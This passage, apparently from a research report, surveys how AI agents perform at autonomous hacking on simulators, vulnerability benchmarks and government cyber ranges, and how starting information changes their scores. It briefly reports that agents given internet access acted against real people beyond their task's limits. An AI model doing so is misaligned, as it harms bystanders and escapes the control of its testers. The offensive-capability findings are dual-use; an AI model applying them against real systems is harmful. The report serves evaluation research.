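Besides its planner, CheckMate has a library of ready-made actions for specialised tools. To separate the effects of the two, the team gave Claude Code a searchable database describing more than 14,000 such tools. CheckMate was still quicker and cheaper, which suggests that the planner itself made a difference. However, each target was a single application, so the experiments show that a planner can help a language model find out what runs on a machine, but not that it helps with finding the machines. Newer models than Sonnet 4.5, which dates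 from 2025, may also benefit less if they keep better track of their own plans.

### What simulators reveal

An agent trained by reinforcement learning does not need a planner. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its policy to get more reward. This can take hundreds of thousands of practice attacks, so researchers use simulators. One of the most widely used is NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, which developed from Schwartz's thesis. NASim describes each machine with a row of numbers, which include its address, its operating system and programs, and whether it is a target. They also show whether the attacker has discovered the machine, can reach it or controls it.

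NASim has a fully observable mode and a partially observable mode, and it uses the partial one by default. The table compares both modes with NASimEmu, a later version of NASim (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023).

| What the agent sees | NASim, full | NASim, partial | NASimEmu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines exist | All of them | All addresses, through the list of actions | Only those it has discovered |
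| What runs on each machine | Everything | What its latest action revealed | Everything its scans have revealed so far |
| Addresses in each new attack | The same | The same | Shuffled |

In the fully observable mode, the agent sees every row before its first action and has no reason to scan a machine for programs. The rows don't include the firewall rules, though, so the agent still lacks a complete map of the network.

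*Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, a page of NASim's documentation, acknowledges that even in partially observable mode the agent has the address of every machine from the start, because its list of actions includes a scan and a set of exploits for each one. If there are 12 actions per machine, a list of 60 actions means there are five machines. The designers accepted this because standard neural networks have a fixed number of outputs and therefore need a fixed list of actions.

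Janisch and colleagues removed several such clues. NASimEmu lists a machine only after the agent has discovered it. It also leaves the agent to decide when to stop, because ending the attack once the last target was taken would reveal that there was nothing left to find.

NASimEmu simplifies discovery in other ways. An exploit always works if the machine runs the matching program, and there are no passwords to find. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes Microsoft's CyberBattleSim as a simulator in which an exploit can reveal passwords and further machines, which is closer to the discoveries that concerned Miller and colleagues.

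### Keeping notes

An agent that sees only the result of its latest action also needs a way to remember earlier ones. Simon and colleagues compared five agents that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, but different kinds of memory. The agents trained in StochNASim, a version of NASim that generates a new network of five to eight machines for each attack. An agent had to gain full control of two target machines, each worth 100 points. It lost 1 point for each scan and 3 for each exploit, and the right exploit worked 90 per cent of the time.

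Observations in StochNASim are ambiguous as well as brief. A zero can mean either that a machine lacks a program or that the agent hasn't looked for it, so an agent that forgets what it has scanned cannot tell which.

| Memory | Training steps before scores levelled off | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | Use all kinds of action about equally, and take far longer than the others |
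| The last few observations | 4 million | Scan little and try one exploit after another |
| Notes of everything found so far | 1 million | Scan, then choose the matching exploit |
| A neural network with a compressed memory (LSTM) | 4 million | Scan, but take almost twice as many steps as the best agents |
| A transformer that can look back at earlier observations | 2 million | Try every exploit without scanning |

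The notes are very simple. They are a table of zeros and ones, which the program updates after each action by the rule

notes = max(old notes, latest observation),

applied to each entry separately. Once a scan has found a program, its entry stays at 1 for the rest of the attack. This agent earned the most. It took about as many steps as the transformer agent and the one that saw the last few observations. All three finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, with total rewards between 140 and 180.

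Guessing did so well partly because each machine had one of two operating systems and one of two services, which left only four possible exploits. If all four are equally likely and the right one always works, trying them in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average, at a cost of 3 each, or 7.5 in total. Scanning for both facts first takes three actions and costs 5 (1 for each scan and 3 for the exploit). Guessing is therefore slightly quicker, and its extra cost of 2.5 is small compared with a target worth 100. With 100 possible exploits, guessing would cost 151.5 on average, while scanning would still cost 5. Keeping notes would probably be a much larger advantage on such a network, though the study didn't test this. The study also didn't include an agent with the full map, so it doesn't show how much the agents lost by having to discover the network.

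### A map learned by heart

An agent can learn a whole network's layout even if it sees only a small part at a time. After thousands of training runs on the office network, it will learn to take the web server, use exploit A on the bookkeeping desktop and go on to the file server. It never needs to scan, because its policy already encodes the layout.

Janisch and colleagues found that researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same unchanging network and measured how much training an agent needed to find the best route, citing NASim as an example. In his 2018 thesis, Schwartz reported that agents that knew only the connections and the available actions could find the best attack on various small networks. In 2021, *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* trained an agent on a fully visible attack graph with 955 nodes. These early results are now mainly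 of historical interest because they show that an agent can find a route through a network it can attack as often as it likes, an opportunity a real intruder rarely has.

Simon and colleagues tested how much such an agent has memorised. They trained one copy of their note-keeping agent on four fixed networks, one of each size, and another on networks that changed for every attack. The first copy learned faster and scored an average of 195 on its four networks, but it failed on 100 new ones. The second scored 167 both on the networks it trained on and on new ones. The difference of 28 roughly indicates how much memorisation raised the first copy's score, although the four fixed networks may also have been easier than average.

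Generating new networks doesn't remove all prior knowledge either. Four of the five agents in the memory comparison did best on networks with seven machines. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the network generator, which always places the seventh machine last and in the same part of the network, where the agents could learn to look for it. An eighth machine adds a new subnetwork, and most agents did worse on networks of that size. The generator also guarantees that every target is vulnerable and reachable. An agent trained on such networks can learn that persistence always works, and it never has to decide whether an attack is hopeless.

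The design of the agent's neural network also matters. In experiments by Janisch and colleagues, an agent with a standard design did well on the kinds of computer network it had trained on but poorly on those with a different size or layout. An agent whose design didn't depend on the number of machines did well on both, though the team describes this evidence as initial.

### The same network with new addresses

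Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, tested whether a much smaller change can confuse an agent. Their simulated company has five office computers, five servers and an outside machine that the intruder uses. The intruder starts on a random office computer and has 100 steps to find certain data on a server, take control of that server and copy the data to the outside machine. The team made six versions of this network that differed only in their addresses. The agents that needed training practised on five, and the team tested every agent on the sixth.

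| Agent | How it handles new addresses | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads what it has found so far as text | 95% |
| Concept learner | Replaces addresses with descriptions, such as "a controlled machine with this service" | 65.5% |
| Language model plus smaller trained models | The large model analyses the situation and the small ones choose the action | 51.6% |
| Two fast adapters (MAML and Reptile) | Practise on the sixth version before the test | 40% and 2.8% |
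| Random choice | Ignores them | 6% |
| Two standard learners (DQN) | Use 12 general features of each possible action | 2.1% and 3.1% |
| Standard learner with text input (DDQN) | Converts the whole observation, including addresses, into numbers | 0% |

The most successful agent used gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. It had no training on any version of the network. At each step, it received the rules, its discoveries so far and its last ten actions. It won 250 of 263 games, in an average of 28 steps. The concept learner needed 50 steps for a win, after 331,000 training games. In 12 of its 13 losses, the language-model agent used up its allowance of invalid actions.

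A likely reason for the difference is that the language model already knew how intrusions generally proceed, for example that an attacker has to find a machine before looking for data on it. The other learners had to acquire this knowledge from the same games that taught them the details of one particular network, and some of them apparently couldn't separate the two.

However, only the addresses were new in the sixth version. In every version, the office computers could reach the same three servers and the machines ran the same programs, so the concept learner could use much of what it had learned about the network in training. It might do worse than its 65.5 per cent on a network with a different layout. The language-model agent had no such advantage, but it used far more computing power for each decision. Ondřej and colleagues warn that the agents did not have equal resources or privileges.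 For instance, the DDQN agent received the complete list of possible actions at the start, and the fast adapters could practise on the test network.

There was also only one test version, and the language-model agent's win rate had varied considerably across the other five. The simulator gives the attacker only five kinds of action, so it is much simpler than the cyber ranges developers use to test language models.

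Simon and colleagues' comparison of fixed and changing networks is better evidence of memorisation than this study's results for the standard learners. The paper puts the DDQN agent's success on the training versions at 100 per cent in one place and zero in another. If the first figure is right, new addresses made its training useless, but if the second is right, it had never learned to attack the network at all. The two DQN agents won 25 and 35 per cent of games when trained and tested on the same version, and only 2 to 3 per cent on the new one. But their 12 inputs contain no addresses, so memorised addresses can't fully explain the drop.

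### When knowledge goes out of date

Simon and colleagues' notes never lose an entry, and CheckMate never removes a fact. Miller and colleagues likewise assume that facts about the network change only if the intruder changes them. All three methods would keep relying on an old scan after an administrator patched the machine.

The 2020 POMDP of Schwartz and colleagues represents the defender by one number, the probability d that a given fact changes at any step. One number is enough because the attacker notices only the defender's changes to the network, not the analysis behind them. If a fact has m possible values and the attacker's current action doesn't affect it, then it

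- keeps its value with probability 1 − d
- changes to each of the other values with probability d ÷ (m − 1).

For a fact that is either true or false, the probability that a finding is still correct n steps later is

½ + ½ (1 − 2d)ⁿ.

If d is 5 per cent, a scan result is 67 per cent likely to be correct after 10 steps and 52 per cent after 30, barely better than chance. The POMDP's usual belief update accounts for this decay, so the attacker scans again when the old result is too doubtful to act on.

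The same calculation applies to a map that the attacker receives at the start. By step 30, its information about what runs on the more distant machines would be almost useless. In a network that changes this quickly, full knowledge helps mainly early in an attack, unless somebody keeps the map up to date.

An attacker rarely knows d in advance, so in one version it has to estimate d during the attack. It starts with a list of possible values and shifts its belief towards a higher d if its earlier findings keep turning out to be wrong.

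In the model, all facts are equally likely to change, and they change independently. A noisy attack is no more likely to provoke a response than a quiet one, but a real defender who noticed an exploit would probably patch the weakness it used. In the simplest version, a changed fact is also equally likely to take any other value, though the model allows other probabilities.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed notes could become unreliable if machines shut down or firewall rules change during an attack. An agent with a learned memory, such as the LSTM or the transformer, could in principle learn which findings to distrust. Both did worse than the hand-designed notes on networks that stayed the same during an attack, and the researchers didn't test them on networks that changed.

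## How much does naming the vulnerability raise a language model's score?

A tester can also tell an agent which weakness to use. Security researchers record known weaknesses in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with a number and a short description for each. A vulnerability is called one-day if it is already public but still unpatched on a particular system, and zero-day if the software's makers don't know about it.

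Tests of language models use these terms more loosely. The agent receives a description of the vulnerability in the one-day setting, but has to find a weakness itself in the zero-day setting. The targets are normally the same in both, so the difference between the two scores comes from the description. This also means that most of the "zero-days" in these tests are old, published vulnerabilities that the organisers don't mention to the agent.

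### GPT-4 and fifteen vulnerabilities

The first widely known comparison is in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including websites and Python packages. The agent it tested could browse the web, use a terminal and run code. With OpenAI's GPT-4 and descriptions of the vulnerabilities, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) at least once in five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7 per cent). Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions, so the team didn't test those models without them.

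GPT-4 succeeded on 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities with a description and on 1 without. A difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the test shows that the descriptions helped, but 15 vulnerabilities are too few to show by how much. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 60 to 98 per cent with a description and from below 1 to 32 per cent without. However, the team kept only vulnerabilities that it could reproduce.

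Without a description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those, so finding the weakness was only part of the difficulty. The descriptions may also have helped GPT-4 work out how to attack, or it may have used up its capacity on the search. It took slightly fewer actions without a description than with one, averaging 21.3 and 24.3 respectively. Fang and colleagues saw it choose one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider others. Some of the 80-point effect therefore probably reflects poor searching, like that of the intruder who attacked the reception desktop and stopped when that failed.

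### Four benchmarks with different levels of help

Later benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) built the comparison into their design.

| Benchmark | Least information | Levels in between | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | The application's web address and eight possible goals | None | The public description as well |
| BountyBench | The code, the running system and user logins | The category of weakness, then also the title of the original report | The full report, a check that the exploit must pass, and any details it needs |
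| CyberGym | The source code | A short description, then also a record of where the program crashes | The patch and the patched code as well |
| Cybench | The challenge and its starting files | None | A series of smaller tasks that lead to the solution |

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents running on GPT-4o against 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, all published in May and June 2024. In its results, the best success rate was 13 per cent in the zero-day setting and 25 per cent in the one-day setting, although its introduction gives 13 per cent as the best one-day figure.

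One of the three, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions when it had five attempts. Zhu and colleagues found that it had discovered weaknesses that were easier to exploit than the ones described. In a payroll program, for example, it broke in through the login form, while the published vulnerability was on another page. Any successful attack counted, so a description could direct the agent away from an easier route. The descriptions did make AutoGPT much faster, cutting its average time per task from 3,642 seconds to 264, though the cost rose from $0.80 to $1.00.

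**BountyBench.** Some companies pay outsiders a bounty for reporting vulnerabilities. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) built tasks from 40 such reports on 25 software systems and gave each agent up to three attempts. The table shows the scores at the two ends of the scale.

| Agent | No hint | Full report | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 62.5 |
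| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 52.5 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 37.5 |
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35.0 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 35.0 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 27.5 |

Codex CLI with o3 was the best agent at finding weaknesses but ranked fourth when every agent had the report. The attempts without hints cost roughly two to nine times as much, depending on the agent.

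However, the score differences between the two ends of the scale reflect more than the description of the vulnerability. With the full report, the agent also gets the program that checks its exploit, so it knows what counts as success. Without hints, it gets credit for any vulnerability on the benchmark's list for that system, which is easier than finding a particular one, but it may get none for a real vulnerability that isn't on the list.

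Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), a different team from CheckMate's, assembled 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects in *CyberGym*. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one, so only the intended vulnerability counts. It doesn't have to take over a machine. The typical project has almost 400,000 lines of code.

With GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded on 3.5 per cent of tasks when it had only the code, and on 9.4 per cent when it also had a description of the vulnerability, typically 24 words long. The 9.4 per cent figure comes from the CyberGym paper and is also cited on Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* page, which documents a rerun of the test. Wang and colleagues report that the crash record and the patch raised the success rate much further.

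Cybench consists of 40 challenges from professional hacking contests, in which competitors break into a deliberately weak program to obtain a secret text called a flag. Many challenges were too hard for the models of 2024, so the benchmark also divides each one into smaller tasks with their own goals. An agent that works through these learns roughly what to do next as well as where the weakness is. It also earns partial credit for them, so agents that never reach the flag can still be compared.

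### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

On two of the four benchmarks, the newest agents have almost no room left to benefit from help. *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, a system in which several agents work in parallel on the freely available model GLM-5.2, solved 97.5 per cent of CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting, according to *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 93.1 per cent on 34 of the 40 tasks. A description could raise the first score by 2.5 points at most. (The tasks may not be identical to those of 2025, since *CyberEvolver* (2026) uses a version 2.1 of the benchmark.)

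The best Cybench score without hints rose from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o to 100 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), but *DoGNAVY-Exploit* reports that the 100 per cent figure covers only 35 of the tasks.

These agents can now find weaknesses that GPT-4o could not. But once an agent solves nearly everything without help, its success rate no longer shows whether a description of the vulnerability would save it time or money, or whether it would still need one for harder targets.

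On CyberGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.6 per cent when given a description of the vulnerability, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Tencent (2026) reports 84.0 per cent for its own system using GLM-5.1. The closest source for scores without a description is *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which used 920 vulnerabilities of the same type. Its agents received only the code and had to find a vulnerability, demonstrate it with a crash and write a patch, usually with a limit of 90 minutes and $10.

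GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9 per cent of these tasks. In 65.9 per cent, it also wrote a patch that stopped its own crash and passed the project's tests. But the patch also fixed the organisers' intended vulnerability in only 22.2 per cent.

If only the intended vulnerability counts, the advantage of having a description seems to have grown from 6 points for GPT-4.1 to around 60 for the models of 2026. The comparison is rough because the newer scores come from different models and sets of tasks, and the score without a description also requires a patch. The growth is still plausible, because GPT-4.1 usually failed even with a description, so having one could not raise its score much. Newer models can usually use a description but still can't reliably guess which of a program's many bugs the organisers mean. The effect can therefore grow as models improve and then shrink once they no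 longer need the help, as it did when the intruder's budget grew in the two-desktop example.

An intruder, however, rarely needs one particular bug. If any vulnerability counts, GPT-5.4 succeeds without a description in about two-thirds of the tasks. Part of the remaining difficulty is also due to the $10 limit. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 crashed the program in 66.3 per cent of tasks instead of 39.7 per cent.

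Recent models still benefit from hints in tests that resemble real websites more closely. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes 110 web vulnerabilities. Telling the agents which part of the application was vulnerable raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. Without that hint, the best agent, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, solved 31 of the 110 tasks (28.2 per cent), given three attempts at each.

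### Why do the effects differ so much?

A description adds little if the agent can get the same information elsewhere. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents try to work out what a compiled patch fixes without readable source code, so the patch already points them to the weakness. On the same 50 tasks, Codex identified the vulnerability 45 times without a description and 43 times with one. It produced a working exploit 12 times without a description and 10 times with one. Kimi produced no working exploits without a description and one with it. In that case, the description cut the time from 10.7 hours to 2.6 and the cost from $56.30 to $9.39.

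| Experiment | Model or agent | Without help | With help | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | 80 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight agents of 2025 | 0–12.5% | 32.5–67.5% | 27.5–62.5 |
| *AgentCyberRange* | Agents of 2026 | 28.2% at best | Varies by agent | Up to 21.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Best GPT-4o agents | 13% | 25% | 12 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 5.9 |
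| *CyberBinGym* | Codex, working exploits | 24% | 20% | −4 |

The experiments allowed different numbers of attempts, so the order of the rows doesn't rank how much descriptions help. GPT-4, for example, exploited 87 per cent of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts, but its average success rate on a single attempt was 40 per cent.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as a description of the vulnerability. Tencent compares its score of 84.0 per cent on CyberGym using GLM-5.1 with the 68.7 per cent that the model's developer reported using Claude Code. The 15.3-point difference is larger than the effect of the descriptions on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. A researcher who changes the agent's software and its starting information together can't tell which raised the score.

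Help can also lower a model's score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares simple with detailed guidance for exploiting known vulnerabilities. Detailed guidance usually worked better, but some models succeeded with the simple version after failing with the detailed one. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six hacking systems that look up information in a built-in library. Removing the library significantly improved three of the six, raising one system's score from 42 to 57. The libraries often returned material that didn't match the target and misled the agents.

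Knowing the correct vulnerability isn't always enough for a model to exploit it. In Peng and colleagues' tests with a published vulnerability, about 57 per cent of the runs matched the target to the right CVE entry but failed to build a working attack.

### Plans, solution code and bits

Other tests give the agent help with the attack itself. In 2025, OpenAI tested models on cyber ranges, networks built for practising attacks, under three conditions. In the first, the model received only its goal and a way into the network. The second added a rough plan, and the third provided partly written solution code to complete. If a model fails with only the goal but succeeds with the plan, it can carry out the steps but couldn't work them out itself. If it needs the code, it also has trouble carrying them out. Because solution code makes up for missing skill as well as missing information, a score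 achieved with it is a poor guide to what naming the vulnerability would achieve.

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in two scenarios where an intruder moves from one machine to another. Agents completed more steps with a plan written by an expert than with their own plan or none. But they often failed even with the expert's plan, for instance because they issued faulty commands or mishandled passwords.

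In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a finer measure in tests of whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself to new machines. When the model got stuck, an expert helped it, and the researchers counted how many bits of information the expert had to supply. Choosing one of N options takes log₂ N bits, so an expert who picks the best of eight possible next steps supplies 3 bits. A model that needs fewer bits is closer to completing the task alone. Unlike a success rate, this measure can show that one model improves on another even when both fail without help.

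BountyBench's smallest hint names the category of weakness from a standard list of fewer than 1,000 categories, so it contains less than 10 bits if all categories are equally likely. With this hint, the eight agents together found vulnerabilities worth $18,705 in bounties, compared with $9,700 without it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace the hint with more computing, by running the agent once with each category as the hint, for up to 1,000 runs. The hint is then worth no more to the attacker than the cost of those extra runs.

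The number of bits doesn't show how useful they are, though. A long description of an irrelevant part of the program can contain far more bits than the name of the right vulnerability category and not help at all. The count also depends on the expert, since a poor one may need to intervene many more times than a good one.

### What else a description changes

A description often reveals how to use a weakness as well as where it is. In one CyberGym example, it names both the faulty function and the condition that makes the program crash. The agent searched the code for those words, found the function and had a working input within nine steps. CyberGym's descriptions are GPT-4.1 rewrites of patch notes by developers who had already understood and fixed the bugs. CyberGym also excluded bugs whose notes didn't give the approximate location and cause. An attacker who reads a vague public warning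 may benefit much less.

Descriptions also change which vulnerability the agent looks for. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn a given vulnerability into a full attack. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained the flag in 36 tasks but used the intended vulnerability in only 15. Counting every flag would therefore give it more than twice the score it would get if only attacks through the intended vulnerability counted. If a test counts any successful attack when the agent has no description, but only attacks through the intended vulnerability when it has one, the effect of the description will look too small.

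A model's training data may also include details of the vulnerability. This can reduce the measured effect of the description, because the model has the information with or without it. It can also increase the effect, if the model retrieves those details only when given the description. Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities in the 2024 study became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11 when given the descriptions, so memorization alone can't explain its success.

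On CyberGym, the description raised GPT-4.1's success rate by about 6 percentage points on older vulnerabilities. On the 142 that became public after the model's training data ended, it raised the number of successes from five to eight, or about 2 points. The difference could arise because the description reminds the model of older vulnerabilities in its training data. It could also be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between older and newer vulnerabilities when the agent had a description, and Shi and colleagues found none without descriptions. With no cost limit, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.2 per cent of the older vulnerabilities and 34.8 per cent of the newer ones.

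These checks are reassuring about the models they covered, but the high zero-day scores of 2026 could still reflect recall. CVE-Bench's vulnerabilities have been public since mid-2024, and the newest models have probably seen their descriptions in training. An agent that recognises an old version of a program may recall what is wrong with it. This is useful against neglected systems, but it doesn't show that the agent can find an unknown weakness. Finding bugs that nobody had reported is better evidence of that ability. In 2025, Wang and colleagues' agents searched the latest versions of 431 projects without any bug descriptions and found 22 such bugs with GPT-5 and seven with GPT-4.1.

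Even in the zero-day setting, the agent can infer from the task that a weakness exists. CVE-Bench's instructions list eight kinds of damage, and its organisers made sure that at least one was possible on every target. Deng, Liu and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) that contest challenges are designed to be solvable, while real systems may have no exploitable weakness.

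An agent that knows there is a vulnerability to find has more reason to keep searching. Tests that use only vulnerable targets also can't show how often the agent would report a weakness that isn't there. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues for measuring such false reports. It also warns that flaws in CyberGym's tasks make differences between scores above about 90 per cent hard to interpret.

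## How much does starting information matter in tests on whole networks?

An agent attacking a network needs to know which machines exist, which of them can reach which others and where the target is, as well as the name of a vulnerability. A researcher could measure the value of a network map by running the same agent on the same network with and without one. None of the main tests of language models on multi-machine networks does this. Starting information varies between the tests, but so do the networks, models, software and budgets, so the tests provide only indirect evidence of a map's value.

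### Ranges with a planted route

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, first tested them on single hacking challenges. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it often had little time with a model before release, so it relied on automated tests, some commissioned and some adapted from public contests. But the institute acknowledges that even expert-level challenges test only isolated skills. A real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute built cyber ranges.

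The best known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, beginning with reconnaissance. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The designers of these earlier ranges deliberately left a series of weaknesses leading to the target. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the ranges as tests of what a model can do after it has gained initial access. In a summary quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the institute likewise notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had explicit instructions to attack and "network access to do so". The agent therefore starts with access but has to explore the network itself.

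In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports, completed it six times out of ten and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that computing budgets also affect performance on these ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during the attack added roughly the same amount of progress, and the study found no point at which this stopped. More computing could therefore make up for part of what a map would provide. The study does not show how much, because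 extra computing also helps an agent with everything else, such as repairing a failed exploit.

A planted route guarantees that the target can be reached. The network generator of Simon and colleagues guarantees the same for its simulated attackers. A planted route also gives the organisers a list of steps, hidden from the agent, so they can record how far an unsuccessful agent got.

### Zero Energy

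The institute's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no planted attack route, and experts had not found a complete one before the models attacked the network. The institute and SpecterOps, a security company, spent five months building and securing the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in such a network.

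Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest account of the starting conditions. The network has separately administered corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. The agent started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login for the company's systems. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research part, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave it this objective "and nothing else".

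The agent learns from the objective itself that the research part exists, that it runs Windows and which account to look for. This covers much of one of the seven kinds of knowledge in the table at the start of the report, namely where the target lies. The agent must discover nearly everything else.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
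| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models are from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

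A map could not have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, which was already 100 per cent. It could only have reduced the 15.4 hours and $168 the model spent, and nobody has published how much of either went on exploring the network. The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. A map might have helped if the model had failed to find the right machines, but not if it had found them and could not break into them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. The Last Ones would leave more room for a map to raise or lower the score, since the later Mythos version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts there.

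Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old machines. An intruder has fewer ways in but also less to explore, so a map would probably save less effort than on a large corporate network.

Other conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the previous few months' security updates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC warned the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also gives the institute's view that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the models or a larger budget could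 improve the results.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a well-run company would have. The models also differed much less on Irregular's shorter tests than on Zero Energy. In Irregular's network attack challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy. A high score on individual network tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can find and complete a long attack.

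### An accidental foothold

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models an advantage the institute had not intended. They were supposed to start outside the network and first take over one of its internet-facing machines. Instead, they could disguise their traffic as coming from inside and reach protected internal services, including the machines that manage accounts and logins, without first taking over anything.

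The institute describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", the usual name for a test in which the attacker already has a foothold. Strictly, the models did not control any machine inside the network, but they could scan and attack the inner machines as though they did. In the small office, this would be like letting the intruder send messages directly to the file server while it still controlled only its own computer.

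As a result, Zero Energy doesn't show how often the models could have broken in from outside. They might have succeeded every time with more effort, or the outer machines might have stopped them. There is no run without the router error to compare with.

The models received only the objective, with no mention of the error. The error did not give them a login, a map or a route to the administrator's password, and they still had to attack well-protected internal services. The error also cannot explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time.

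The institute plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. If it keeps the network, the models and the budgets the same, the difference between the two scores will be the combined effect of the foothold's access and the knowledge that access makes available.

### No answer to leak

Designers who plant a route through a test network know its steps in advance and have usually carried them out to check that the route works. The answer can then reach the agent by accident. The instructions may mention the one program that matters, or a later model may train on a published solution. Designers also tend to plant weaknesses they know well, and a model trained on the same textbooks may guess them without exploring much. In each case, the agent starts with more information than the test's description suggests.

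Nobody had a complete route through Zero Energy, so none could leak to the models. The models could use general knowledge of Windows networks from their training, but without internet access they could not look up recent vulnerabilities during the attack.

Internet access is a source of information, and withholding it makes a test less like a real attack. The AI Security Institute has at times given agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In August 2026, it reported that some agents had used this access to act against real people, beyond the limits of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming.

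Failure is harder to interpret when the organisers haven't planted a route. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only model tested, its score of zero could have meant either that it was too weak or that the network had no way in. The Astra models' success showed that there was a way in, at least for the network with the router error. Without a known route, organisers also have no list of steps for measuring partial progress.

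The advantage also does not last, because the records of the 23 successful runs now contain complete solutions to Zero Energy, although many may be alike. If those records became public, Zero Energy would have the same problem as a range with a planted route.

### Source code or an ordinary account

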